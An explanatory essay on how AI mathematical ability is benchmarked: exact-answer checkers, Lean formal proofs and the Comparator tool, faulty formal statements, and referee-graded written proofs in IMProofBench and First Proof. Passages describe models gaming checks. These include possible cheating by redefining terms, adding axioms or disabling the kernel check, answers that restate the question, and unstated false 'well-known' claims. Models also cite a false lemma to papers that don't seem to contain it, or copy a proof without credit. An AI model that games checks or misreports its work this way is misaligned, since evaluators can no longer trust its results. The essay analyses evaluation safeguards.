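Romik uses the Riemann hypothesis to show that this format can exclude proofs. The hypothesis says that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on a single line. One zero off the line would disprove it, and a program could confirm that zero by calculation, so a disproof would meet the benchmark's requirement for a checkable answer. A proof wouldn't meet the requirement, because it would have to rule out such a zero among infinitely many, and calculating more of them would never be enough.

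Epoch AI didn't ask for a disproof either, because most mathematicians believed the hypothesis was true. Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026 (Binder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*). Because the benchmark accepts only checkable objects, it could not include this problem, the most famous one that AI has solved.

The same restriction affects less famous problems. Adamczewski and Bloom object that most open problems lack this gap between finding a solution and checking it. Epoch AI says its problems lean towards combinatorics and number theory and leave out a great many important questions. It also warns that AI may be unusually good at problems a program can check, in which case success on the benchmark would be weaker evidence of its ability in the rest of mathematics.

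A program can check some general statements with help from a theorem that people have already proved. The Ramsey number R(k, k) is the smallest number of party guests that guarantees either k people who all know one another or k people who are all strangers. Mathematicians had shown that it grows no faster than roughly 3.7992 to the power of k. On HorizonMath, GPT-5.4 Pro lowered 3.7992 to 3.6961. The new bound covers every large k, but a theorem from 2024 reduces proving it to finding a few functions that satisfy certain inequalities. The model supplied the functions, and the checker tested the inequalities across the whole range.

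In July 2026 Romik also predicted at least one dramatic new result from AI within a year, but he thought that for at least that long AI's breakthroughs would have fairly short proofs and would mostly be counterexamples or rare objects. Some results from that summer fitted this forecast well. Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about polynomial maps, and an OpenAI model disproved Connes's rigidity conjecture. In August, however, a Claude model proved a general theorem, that more than two thirds of the zeros in the Riemann hypothesis lie on the line.

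By autumn, Romik's forecast about counterexamples looked wrong. Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples (21%) among the 372 results that OpenAI released in October, and most of the rest are general proofs. This is weak evidence against the forecast, because Romik was talking about breakthroughs and most of the 372 results are more modest. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, four months after he wrote, is stronger evidence because it was a breakthrough.

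Someone following only Open Problems could easily have missed this change. Four of the five solutions in the table above are constructions, because the benchmark is designed for them. People had to judge the fifth without the checker.

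## Accepting formal proofs as answers

A program can test whether a table of +1s and −1s is a Hadamard matrix, but it can't show that a claim holds for every whole number by testing them one at a time. That takes a proof, which a program can check if the solver writes it in a strict enough language. An evaluator who accepts such *formal proofs* can ask for proofs of general theorems, solved or unsolved, without an answer key. The evaluator also has to write the question in the same language, and errors are far more common in this step than in the checking.

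### A short theorem in Lean

Leonardo de Moura introduced the programming language Lean in 2013 while at Microsoft. Here is a complete theorem in Lean, that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```lean
theorem even_sum (a b : ℕ) (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k) (hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m) :
    ∃ n, a + b = 2 * n := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by omega⟩
```

Everything before `:= by` is the statement. It means that for any natural numbers a and b, if a = 2k for some k and b = 2m for some m, then a + b = 2n for some n. The last three lines are the proof. The first two extract k and m from the assumptions. The third gives k + m as the required n and uses `omega`, a routine for simple whole-number arithmetic, to do the remaining calculation.

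Lean expands these lines into a *proof term*, a full record of the rule or earlier theorem behind each step. Lean's kernel checks this term against the statement. It treats the statement as a data type and the proof as an object of that type, much like a compiler checking that a function meant to return a number doesn't return a word. The kernel doesn't rely on `omega` or on whoever wrote the proof, so if a bug in `omega` produced a nonsensical term, the kernel would reject it. An evaluator can therefore accept a proof from an untrusted model without anyone reading it.

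In Lean, a writer can type `sorry` where a proof should be. The course notes *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* explain that Lean still compiles the file but records the gap as an extra axiom, which a single command reveals.

Most interesting proofs build on earlier results. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, reports that Mathlib, Lean's shared library, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. A proof that needs the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality can cite it from Mathlib. The definitions are just as useful to an evaluator, because a question about prime numbers or the zeta function can use a definition that experts have already examined.

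### A valid proof of the wrong statement

The kernel checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement. People have to judge whether that statement has the same meaning as the original question, a property called *statement fidelity*.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles the statement, because a statement doesn't have to be true to compile. Only an attempted proof of it would fail to compile.

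The opposite mistake is to make a statement too weak. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* takes the fact that every prime above 2 is odd and gives a faulty version about a prime p that equals 4. No such prime exists, so the theorem is vacuously true and the kernel accepts a one-line proof.

If a formal statement is too weak, a model can earn a point with little work. If the statement is accidentally false, nobody can prove it, so a test that accepts only proofs contains an impossible item. The same error is worse in a test that also accepts disproofs. If a formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem didn't exclude zero, for example, a model could "disprove" the theorem by setting a, b and c to 0.

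### FrontierMath Erdős

Thomas Bloom's website lists 1,217 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, of which 652 were unsolved in August 2026. Bloom chose 68 of the unsolved problems for FrontierMath Erdős, selecting the most interesting and apparently difficult ones. He included a problem only if a human's solution to it would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. It gets one attempt, limited to $300 and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access, but it can run code and search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. Adamczewski and Bloom report that GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

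Epoch AI then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. These brought the total to five conjectures, for over $220,000 in computing costs:

| Problem | What the conjecture claims, roughly | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets of whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums can't be packed much tighter than the powers of 2 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
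| 74 | A graph can be very close to two-colourable and still need infinitely many colours | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | The sums of pairs from any n numbers involve many different primes | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | A graph with enough edges contains every tree of a certain size | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Every fraction from 1 up to 2 is the growth rate in some problem about graphs that avoid a smaller graph | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

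Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns how small the largest number can be in a set of n positive whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums. In the set 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the largest number is half of 2ⁿ. Some sets have a slightly smaller largest number, such as 3, 5, 6 and 7, where 7 is less than half of 2⁴. For large n, the best known construction had brought the largest number down to about 22% of 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that the largest number could never fall below some fixed percentage of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that for any percentage, however small, some large sets go below it. No single set could have shown this, so a checker that tests individual objects could not have accepted the answer.

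The model found its first disproof of Problem 1 during the official run. OpenAI hadn't yet published the model's prices, so Epoch AI calculated the run's cost using the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. At the correct prices the disproof cost $405, so it didn't count. One such case moves the score from 3% to 4%, so a score based on two successes is rough.

Repeated attempts are informative here because a correct guess doesn't count without a proof, whereas on a test with short answers, enough guesses eventually produce a correct one. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on Problems 74 and 126 every time, and the six disproofs of Problem 74 used three distinct arguments. Epoch AI also made 172 attempts on 56 of the other 63 conjectures, between two and five on each, and none succeeded. More attempts at this scale would probably have added little.

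Other people soon made faster progress. According to Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark page, 17 of the 68 conjectures had been solved by 29 October, and OpenAI's October release accounted for many of them. That count includes solutions from any source, so it isn't comparable with the 3%. No model tested by then had training data recent enough to include any of the solutions. For later models, Epoch AI can drop the solved conjectures and compare all models on the rest.

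### Checking a submission that might cheat

A model may try to get an answer accepted without proving the required statement. Epoch AI therefore uses Comparator, a tool from the organisation that develops Lean. According to Comparator's page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the evaluator supplies a list of permitted axioms and a trusted file that contains the statement with `sorry` in place of a proof. The model supplies its solution in a second file.

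Comparator compiles both files in isolation and checks that the theorem statement and every definition it depends on are identical in both. Otherwise a model could redefine "prime" so that the theorem became trivial while its wording stayed the same. Comparator then lists the axioms that the proof uses and rejects any beyond Lean's standard three. These axioms let one treat two statements that imply each other as equal, merge equivalent objects into one, and pick an element from any non-empty collection. An axiom that asserts the conjecture fails this test, and so does `sorry`. Finally, Comparator reruns the whole proof through the kernel, because a submission can switch off the kernel's check while it compiles.

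Only the text of the submission leaves the model's workspace, so a model gains nothing by tampering with its own copy of Lean or Mathlib.

An evaluator still has to trust Comparator, the isolation and the kernel. The kernel has had bugs that could let a false proof through. Epoch AI writes in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that Lean surely has more such bugs, but it expects them to cause false acceptances extremely rarely. A second, independently written kernel reduces the risk, because a false proof would have to exploit a bug in both.

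### Faults in formal statements

FrontierMath Erdős takes 50 of its 68 statements from an open collection maintained by Google DeepMind. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes the collection, which has 7,559 statements: 1,642 open conjectures, 2,923 solved problems and 2,994 simpler supporting statements. Its contributors have fixed 291 formalizations that did not match the intended mathematics.

| Source of the fault | Cases | Example |
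|---|---|---|
| Lean's syntax | 9 | A misplaced bracket applied a limit to an equation instead of a fraction |
| Lean's definitions | 103 | "All coefficients are odd" included the endless zeros after a polynomial's last term, so no polynomial qualified |
| Mistranslation | 140 | The formalizer left out a condition that the source included |
| Unstated convention | 23 | A question intended for large N also covered N = 1 |
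| Misquotation in the literature | 15 | "At most" a certain number of colours had become "exactly" that number |
| Error in the original problem | 1 | The problem lacked an upper bound, without which it is trivial |

In 252 of the 291 cases, the informal problem was fine and the formalizer made the mistake. But some faults are hard to blame on anyone. One of the mathematician Ben Green's open problems is whether, for any two large sets A and B of whole numbers up to N, some number in A plus some number in B must be composite, meaning a product of smaller numbers. Mathematicians would assume that N is large, but the first formal version covered every N from 1 upwards. When N = 1, both sets can contain only the number 1, so the only sum is 2, which is prime. A prover could therefore have disproved the formal version in one line without addressing the intended problem.

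A list of corrections includes only the faults that somebody noticed. For a better estimate, the project's team audited a fixed set of 100 statements and found 14 unfaithful ones. Seven were still valid problems of at least the same difficulty, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. On this set, a perfect prover could therefore lose four points because of faulty statements, and a weak one could gain at most three. These faults are much milder than those in FrontierMath's original problems, 42% of which needed correction or removal. The comparison favors the formal statements a little, because 43 of the 100 were simple tests and basic facts about definitions, which are easier to state correctly than research problems.

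AI provers help to find the remaining faults. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof regularly tries to prove and disprove statements across the collection, and when people inspect its successes, they mostly find faulty statements. An unexpectedly easy proof or disproof of a famous conjecture is therefore evidence first that the formal statement is faulty. Contributors also write small test theorems for each new definition, as a programmer tests a function. If a definition of "prime" lets someone prove that 9 is prime, contributors can tell it is wrong before it produces a strange result about a conjecture.

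A fault in a formal statement doesn't always invalidate the result. The formal version of Erdős Problem 124 once had an unintended extra assumption, but the AI proof didn't use it, so the proof also worked for the correct statement.

Epoch AI couldn't take 18 of the statements in FrontierMath Erdős from the collection, so it had AI write the Lean code for them, and Bloom reviewed each one. At the launch, Epoch AI said that its staff aren't Lean experts and that it was looking for further expert review.

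### Answers that restate the question

Many problems ask for a number, a function or a set. In Lean, the solver must then fill in two blanks, one for the answer and one for a proof that it is correct.

Requiring a formal proof rules out lucky guesses, but a solver can still restate the question as the answer. Suppose an item asks which primes have the form x² + 5y². The intended answer is 5 and the primes that leave remainder 1 or 9 when divided by 20. A solver could instead enter "the set of all primes of the form x² + 5y²" and prove it correct in one word, because every set equals itself.

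*Formal Conjectures* acknowledges that Lean can't check whether an answer is mathematically meaningful. An evaluator can instead restrict the form of the answer. If the answer is a whole number, the rule can require ordinary digits. For the primes above, it could require a divisor and a list of remainders. HorizonMath restricts formulas in the same way by banning integrals and infinite series. Such rules are easy to write for numbers but harder for sets and functions, where a good answer may take an unexpected form that a person has to review.

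An item also needs to specify the kind of number in advance. If it asks for 1/2 × 2 without doing so, a solver could work in the natural numbers, where Lean rounds 1/2 down to 0, and correctly prove that the answer is 0.

FrontierMath Erdős avoids the difficulty by asking only for proofs and disproofs. Its Hadwiger–Nelson problem asks how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, so the benchmark has three conjectures, one for each number. A solver who proves any one of them can immediately disprove the other two, so the problem is worth three of the 68 points. Using a separate conjecture for each possible answer works only when few possible answers remain.

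### OpenAI's October release

The 722 papers that OpenAI published on 6 October 2026 were the largest test so far of whether people can check AI mathematics as fast as models produce it. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model, and it reported full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems in the release and special cases of another 27%. Four days later, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, even for the 42% that came with complete Lean proofs.

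Those Lean proofs established that about 156 precisely worded statements are true. Someone who knows both Lean and the field must separately check whether these are the statements mathematicians had been trying to prove.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised more formalizations as the company obtained them. By 12 November, about 290 of the theorems had some Lean code, by Xena's count. For around 38 of these, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which is impressive but isn't the conjecture. OpenAI had said only that the code went with the papers, and had never promised that it would state their main theorems.

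According to the same post, nobody had yet run the necessary checks systematically, though its author had no reason to expect failures. The limited evidence favours the formal proofs. The three papers that OpenAI withdrew came without Lean code and shared a sign error, which is the kind of mistake a kernel catches.

Some of the statements are also easy to check. One result the model proved is that the zeta function, which encodes how the primes are distributed, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The paper is 199 pages long, but Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the function. A number theorist who knows Lean could compare those nine lines with the claim in a few minutes. Someone outside OpenAI has also rerun the check.

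The release's paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, about whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions, is harder for a person to check. It is 62 pages long and depends on two other new papers from the same release, so a reader has to check all three or take two on trust. A Lean proof has to include every result it relies on or list it as an assumption.

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

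The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude came out on 20 November 2026 without a paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that the release consisted of a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean source code. Reading the code at one line a second for eight hours a day would take 590 days.

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in one day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes four separate checks. The first concerned the statement, which takes up only two lines in Mathlib. In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is 1/2. The condition s ≠ 1 is needed because the function is infinite at 1 and Lean has to assign it some arbitrary value there. Experts in Lean and number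 theory had vetted the formal statement, and nobody could have tailored it to the proof, because Loeffler and Stoll had published it for Mathlib in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), 16 months before the proof appeared.

For the second check, dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Compiling can be an obstacle with proofs of this size. When Anthropic asked the Xena post's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, so the company lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

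The third check was that the code proves Mathlib's statement and not a similar one. Two independent comparison tools confirmed that the two statements match exactly. The fourth check was that the proof is valid. Lean's own kernel and several independently written checkers accepted it. Two of these checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false theorem, as long as ordinary set theory is consistent. All of them worked from an exported copy of the proof that can't run code, so nothing hidden in the source files could interfere.

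Checking the proof took a modest amount of computing. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that con-leche checked the whole proof in just over three minutes on a large machine, while another checker took 28 minutes. Sutherland also confirmed that the proof uses only the three standard axioms. The exported file is 62 gigabytes, but anyone with enough memory can download it and repeat the check.

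The contrast with the October release comes mostly from the statements, since the kernel is just as reliable in both cases. The Riemann hypothesis had one famous statement, already in Mathlib, that a whole community wanted to check. The October release contained hundreds of statements, many of them new to Lean and of interest to a handful of specialists.

### Correct mathematics that doesn't score

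This format penalizes proofs that rely on results missing from Mathlib. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among n points in the plane. The written proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the paper cited a deep theorem that wasn't in Mathlib, so the formalizers had to prove it from scratch. A model with a $300 budget might find such an argument but score nothing because it couldn't afford to formalize it.

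Mathlib will keep growing, but too late to help with this test. An evaluator could also add well-known published theorems to the permitted axioms, so that models can cite them as mathematicians do in papers. However, an incorrectly stated axiom may contradict the others, and Lean would then accept a proof of any statement. Each added theorem would need the same careful review as the conjectures.

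A related objection is that the score mixes two skills, finding a proof and formalizing it. Binder estimates that AI companies spent an average of about $110 to solve an open problem and $940 to formalize a solution. These estimates are very uncertain and come from different sets of problems, and a few expensive cases pull up the average for formalizing. Still, they suggest that formalizing could use up much of a $300 budget.

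Results on solved problems support the same conclusion. With Lean tools, Claude Opus 5 proved 68 of the 100 audited statements from *Formal Conjectures*, although 96 were provable and many were simple. Without tools it averaged 39. The four models that scored zero on FrontierMath Erdős may therefore have lacked the mathematical ideas, or may have had some of them but run out of money while working in Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom themselves warn that the scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability.

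Requiring a formal proof tests whether a model can formalize an argument as well as find one. This matters less to someone who wants proofs they can rely on, since they would consider a correct argument unfinished until the model could formalize it. Formalizing is also getting easier. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) gives instructions that he says any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own results. An evaluator who wants to test formalization separately can give the model a finished written proof to formalize.

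Some questions are hard even to state formally. A draft formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize problems, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib lacks. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions, written by AI, and the Xena post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. That is reasonable, since a wrong definition of one of the groups would probably leave a gap in the list and make the theorem false. But this reasoning only works for a theorem that people already believe. If a model disproved the Hodge conjecture as stated, people would first suspect a mistake in those 10,000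 lines.

Formal proofs also influence which fields get tested, but differently from exact answers. The exact-answer questions in the Leipzig benchmark leaned heavily towards algebraic geometry and included no logic. *Formal Conjectures* has 7,559 statements, with 180 in algebraic geometry and 120 in logic. Most of the statements, 4,689, are in number theory, partly because so many come from Erdős and from an encyclopedia of integer sequences. Using both formats covers more of mathematics than either does alone.

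FrontierMath Erdős also gives no credit for some results that mathematicians value. If a model showed that one of the conjectures implies another famous unsolved problem, many mathematicians would think there was little more to say about the conjecture, but the model would score zero. And if a conjecture can be neither proved nor disproved from Lean's axioms, no submission can pass.

### Valid proofs that explain little

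Mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true, and they can't learn that from a kernel's verdict. Bloom has written informal accounts of GPT-6 Astra's five solutions, but he describes them as placeholders until experts have digested the proofs. For Problem 1, the model built a sequence of matrices with particular properties. While trying to understand the argument, Bloom used his knowledge of the subject to recast it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), which he found more natural.

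*How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports large-scale formalization but warns that a hurried, badly coordinated effort would probably do lasting damage to mathematics as a whole.

How much the objection matters to an evaluator depends partly on the purpose of the test. LeanEval, a set of formalization problems on Lean's own site, accepts any correct proof that passes Comparator and by design ignores whether the code is readable or reusable. That rule is sensible for measuring whether a model can prove things, but training a model to do well under it does not reward writing proofs that anyone could learn from.

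## Grading written proofs

Mathematicians write most proofs in ordinary prose, for other people to read. An evaluator who accepts such proofs can set problems from almost any field and give credit for a clear explanation, but someone has to read every submission and decide whether its argument is valid.

### What a correct answer can hide

The graph-counting problem from IMProofBench, the benchmark of written proofs, requires a formula for the number of graphs at every whole number g. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly counted 2, 9 and 21 graphs for g = 2, 3 and 4. It then wrote, without giving a reason, that the formula was quadratic. The quadratic that fits those three counts predicts 119 graphs for g = 8, but the correct number is 114. The model still received partial credit, because the count at g = 3 is the answer to one of the follow-up questions.

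GPT-5 also fitted a formula to computed counts, and earned full marks. It had first worked out on theoretical grounds that the formula must be a cubic whose coefficients repeat in a cycle of six. Four values determine a cubic, so four counts for each position in the cycle are enough to fix the formula for every g from 3 upwards. Gemini had only guessed the shape of its formula. If that guess had happened to be right, a program that compared only final numbers would have given both models the same mark.

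Errors in long proofs are often small and hard to spot. Schmitt and his colleagues, who built IMProofBench, found that a model typically adds a single false claim or convenient assumption that makes the problem much easier, often calling it a "well-known result". Different models sometimes take the same shortcut. Claude Opus 4.6 made logical errors in 40% of its solutions. Across all models, 10% of solutions contained a fundamental misunderstanding of a mathematical concept.

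### Answers and proofs on the same benchmark

IMProofBench has 77 problems from 44 mathematicians, who describe 23 of the problems as open research questions. Models can run code, use mathematical software and search the web. Each problem's author marks the proofs from 0 to 3 without knowing which model wrote them. A program marks 129 follow-up questions, which have exact answers.

GPT-5.4 scored 75% on final answers across the 45 problems that have both kinds of marking, and wrote complete proofs for 49% of all 77 problems. Where nobody had marked a proof, a statistical model estimated the mark from GPT-5.4's other results and the problem's difficulty. Because the two percentages cover different sets of problems, they don't show that about a third of its correct answers lacked a valid proof. Since 49% of 77 is about 38 problems, GPT-5.4 could in principle have proved every answer it got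 right among the 45.

The scores also depend on the scoring rules. GPT-5.4's final-answer score rose to 84% when Schmitt and his colleagues included every problem with follow-up questions and gave partial credit. The 49% includes only proofs with full marks, so a proof that earned 2 out of 3 adds nothing.

Better evidence comes from comparing final-answer marks with proof marks on the same problems. Their correlation was 0.51, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Statistically, the final-answer marks account for only about a quarter of the variation in the proof marks. Schmitt and his colleagues consider final answers a useful proxy for a model's ability, which seems fair for ranking models roughly, but a correct answer is much weaker evidence that a particular proof is sound.

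The proof marks are uncertain. When more than one person marked the same solutions, they gave the same mark 56% of the time and came within one point 90% of the time. They agreed 94% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 67% of the time on whether the logic was faulty. Some of the disagreement arose because the second marker didn't know that a theorem the model cited was real. The problem's author, who gives the official mark, is less likely to make that mistake.

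### Matolcsi's objection to numerical answers

A model that is good at finding answers may still be poor at writing proofs. OpenAI reported that its model o3-mini solved 32% of FrontierMath with a Python tool. In early 2025, David Matolcsi, a former olympiad medallist, wrote in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* that, as far as he knew, the same model couldn't solve any recent problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad. He also tried it on KöMaL, a Hungarian competition for school students, and judged it about as good as the country's best eighth-grader.

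In one KöMaL problem, solvers must decide whether a grasshopper can visit every positive whole number exactly once while making a jump of every positive length exactly once. o3-mini got even the yes-or-no answer wrong every time Matolcsi tried it. Five Hungarian students in the eighth and ninth grades had solved the problem that December. Matolcsi suspected that many FrontierMath problems needed fewer ideas than they appeared to, and he recommended that benchmarks require proofs.

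Matolcsi was comparing one configuration's numerical answers with a weaker configuration's proofs, a weakness he partly acknowledged. OpenAI's 32% came from a more powerful set-up than the public could use, and Epoch AI's own test of o3-mini gave 11%. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, replied that OpenAI's model had spent far longer reasoning and was often good at using the time to correct itself. Some of the gap Matolcsi saw therefore probably came from the difference in computing.

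His description of what models can prove is now badly out of date. Later in 2025, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues reported in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* that even the best of three leading models earned at least 6 points out of 7 on fewer than 30% of contest problems. By October 2026, GPT-6 Astra could solve seven of ten unpublished research problems on its first attempt. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists much larger results from the months before, including OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can become infinite in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. The proof came with about 230,000 lines of Lean.

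### First Proof's three batches

The result for GPT-6 Astra comes from First Proof, a project led by the mathematicians Mohammed Abouzaid, Nikhil Srivastava, Rachel Ward and Lauren Williams. They collect problems that researchers have solved in their own work but not yet published, so no model can look up the solutions.

| | Batch 1 (February 2026) | Batch 2 (June 2026) | Batch 3 (October 2026) |
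|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof allowed | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the AI systems | The participants | First Proof | First Proof |
| Who judged the proofs | Anyone, in an online discussion | 30 referees | 30 referees |
| Marks | None | Four verdicts, from "essentially flawless" to "reject" | −1 to 1 for correctness, with separate scores for exposition and attribution |
| Problems solved by at least one entrant | At least 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

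First Proof's first batch of math problems was an informal experiment in which companies and the public had a week to work on the problems. The Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* reports that some solutions were nearly impossible to check. It was also hard to tell how much people had helped. Scientific American describes several entries that seemed to come from weeklong dialogues with a model, with mathematicians checking the results.

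For the second batch, First Proof ran every system itself, with a 24-hour limit and no human help. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers chose the problems. Contributors could not discuss their problems with an AI system unless its provider kept no data. Each contributor wrote a full solution for another expert to check, and recorded in advance how new and how difficult the argument was. The organisers then gave several models 30 minutes on each candidate problem. They dropped two, one because a model immediately reduced it to a published result and the other because a model found a reference that made it easy. The models solved none of the final ten in this screening, so these problems were probably harder for AI than a typical short result from a research paper.

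None of the ten problems would work as an exact-answer item in its original form. Four are yes-or-no questions, and four state the result and ask for a proof. Another asks for a "combinatorial interpretation" of certain numbers, meaning a natural collection of objects that those numbers count.

The remaining problem, from Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, has no complete known answer. Several weights add up to 1, and a random process keeps each of them with probability p. The task is to find every p for which, whatever the weights are, the kept ones have at least a probability of p of adding up to p or more. Milojević and Sudakov proved that this holds for all p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, and suspect that it holds up to 1/3. ProofCouncil, a system from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University that makes many calls to several models, missed their main idea but proved the claim for p = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on,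 and for a second family of fractions. It also found counterexamples for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. A checker would have had no suitable stored answer to compare this with. All three referees judged it correct and partly new, and recommended only minor revisions.

The 30 referees reviewed 39 submissions from four systems, with two or three referees per submission. They knew the systems only by animal names such as Ocelot and Badger. A solution passed if the editors rated it essentially flawless or in need of minor revisions. First Proof counted a mistake as minor if a referee would trust any expert in the area to fix it and would not need to check the fix.

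The referees' verdicts varied widely. One system impressed them with a new approach to a problem about random heat flow. That problem had taken its three human authors four to five weeks. No system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry, though its author had needed only about two weeks of part-time work. In a failed attempt at the problem about random weights, a system relied on a false lemma and cited papers that didn't seem to contain it. More generally, the referees complained that models wrote out routine steps in great detail and then passed over the hardest step with a phrase such as "standard arguments".

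### What more computing bought

First Proof (2026) reports that in the third batch, ProofCouncil solved nine of ten problems for $1,888, and GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven for $36. Each system solved two more problems than it or its predecessor did in June, and at a lower cost. The two extra problems could be luck, especially since the problems were different, but the cost of using OpenAI's model clearly fell, from $117 to $36. ProofCouncil, which used GPT-6 Astra among other models, solved two more problems than GPT-6 Astra alone, at an additional cost of more than $900 each. First Proof expresses concern that access to computing could become a barrier to basic research in mathematics.

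Humanize, which runs on the open-weight model Kimi K3, cost about $2,000 and solved none of the problems. All its submissions contained major errors. Reviewers found it generally weaker than the best model of December 2025.

The batch also introduced negative marks to encourage systems to leave a problem blank when they had no sound proof. This addressed a weakness that Schmitt and his colleagues had found: models almost never admitted that they couldn't solve a problem, even an open one. Marks ranged from −1 to 1, so a system should submit a proof only if it is more likely right than wrong. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), a blank earned 0, and a submission with a score of at least 0.5 counted as correct. Siege, Anthropic's entry, left five problems blank and solved three of the other five.

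The headline results don't reflect this caution, because the count of solved problems would be the same if Siege had submitted five confident wrong proofs instead of leaving five blanks. An evaluator who wants to reward restraint should report the total score, or at least the number of wrong submissions, next to the number of correct ones.

### Correct proofs that a journal would reject

Richard Schwartz's problem in the second batch is closely related to his recent theorem about paper Möbius bands, the loops made by joining the ends of a strip of paper after a half twist. He had proved that the strip must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. For First Proof, he restated the question so that nobody could apply his theorem directly.

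Three systems solved it, all by translating his published proof into the new setting. ProofCouncil followed parts of his paper line by line. It used his terms, such as "T-patterns" and "bends", and even his labels for points, but never cited him. Abouzaid and colleagues write that a journal would probably have rejected such a submission immediately. The proof passed in First Proof because the rules didn't allow a correct and comprehensible proof to rank below "minor revisions", however bad its citations.

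Missing citations can change what a correct proof shows about the solver, which matters even to an evaluator who only wants to measure reasoning. Schwartz expected a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof to solve the problem fairly quickly. Someone who didn't know it might need years, since the original question had been open for almost 50 years. A reader who sees only an uncredited proof could easily mistake a competent adaptation for a major discovery.

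Referees found missing or incorrect citations in 23 of the 39 submissions in the second batch. In the third batch, models cited the literature substantially better, but reviewers judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) points out that current mathematical AI systems check whether a proof is correct but not whether it is new. A Lean proof of Schwartz's problem could therefore have passed even if it copied his argument in full.

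Writing has improved less. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions in the third batch received a negative average score for exposition, although nine of the ten were correct. In June, referees had complained about needless notation, proofs of facts that no mathematician would bother to prove, and geometry without figures. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) gives each solution separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution. This is better than combining them, because readers can ignore the qualities that don't matter for their purpose.

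### How lenient are model graders?

Expert referees are scarce, so several teams have tested whether a model can mark proofs. Ma and colleagues built ProofBench for this purpose, using 435 proofs that three models wrote for 145 problems from six contests, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam, an American university competition. Five people with strong contest records marked the proofs from 0 to 7. When two of them marked the same proof, their marks were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

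The experts used a *marking scheme* for each problem, which lists the steps that earn points and the mistakes that lose them. In one problem, the solver must prove that a certain polynomial has a non-real root. The scheme gives one point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, two for showing that two related polynomials lack the same power of x, two for deducing that a third polynomial lacks two consecutive powers, and two for proving that such a polynomial can't have only distinct real roots. A solution that completes only the first two steps gets at most three points.

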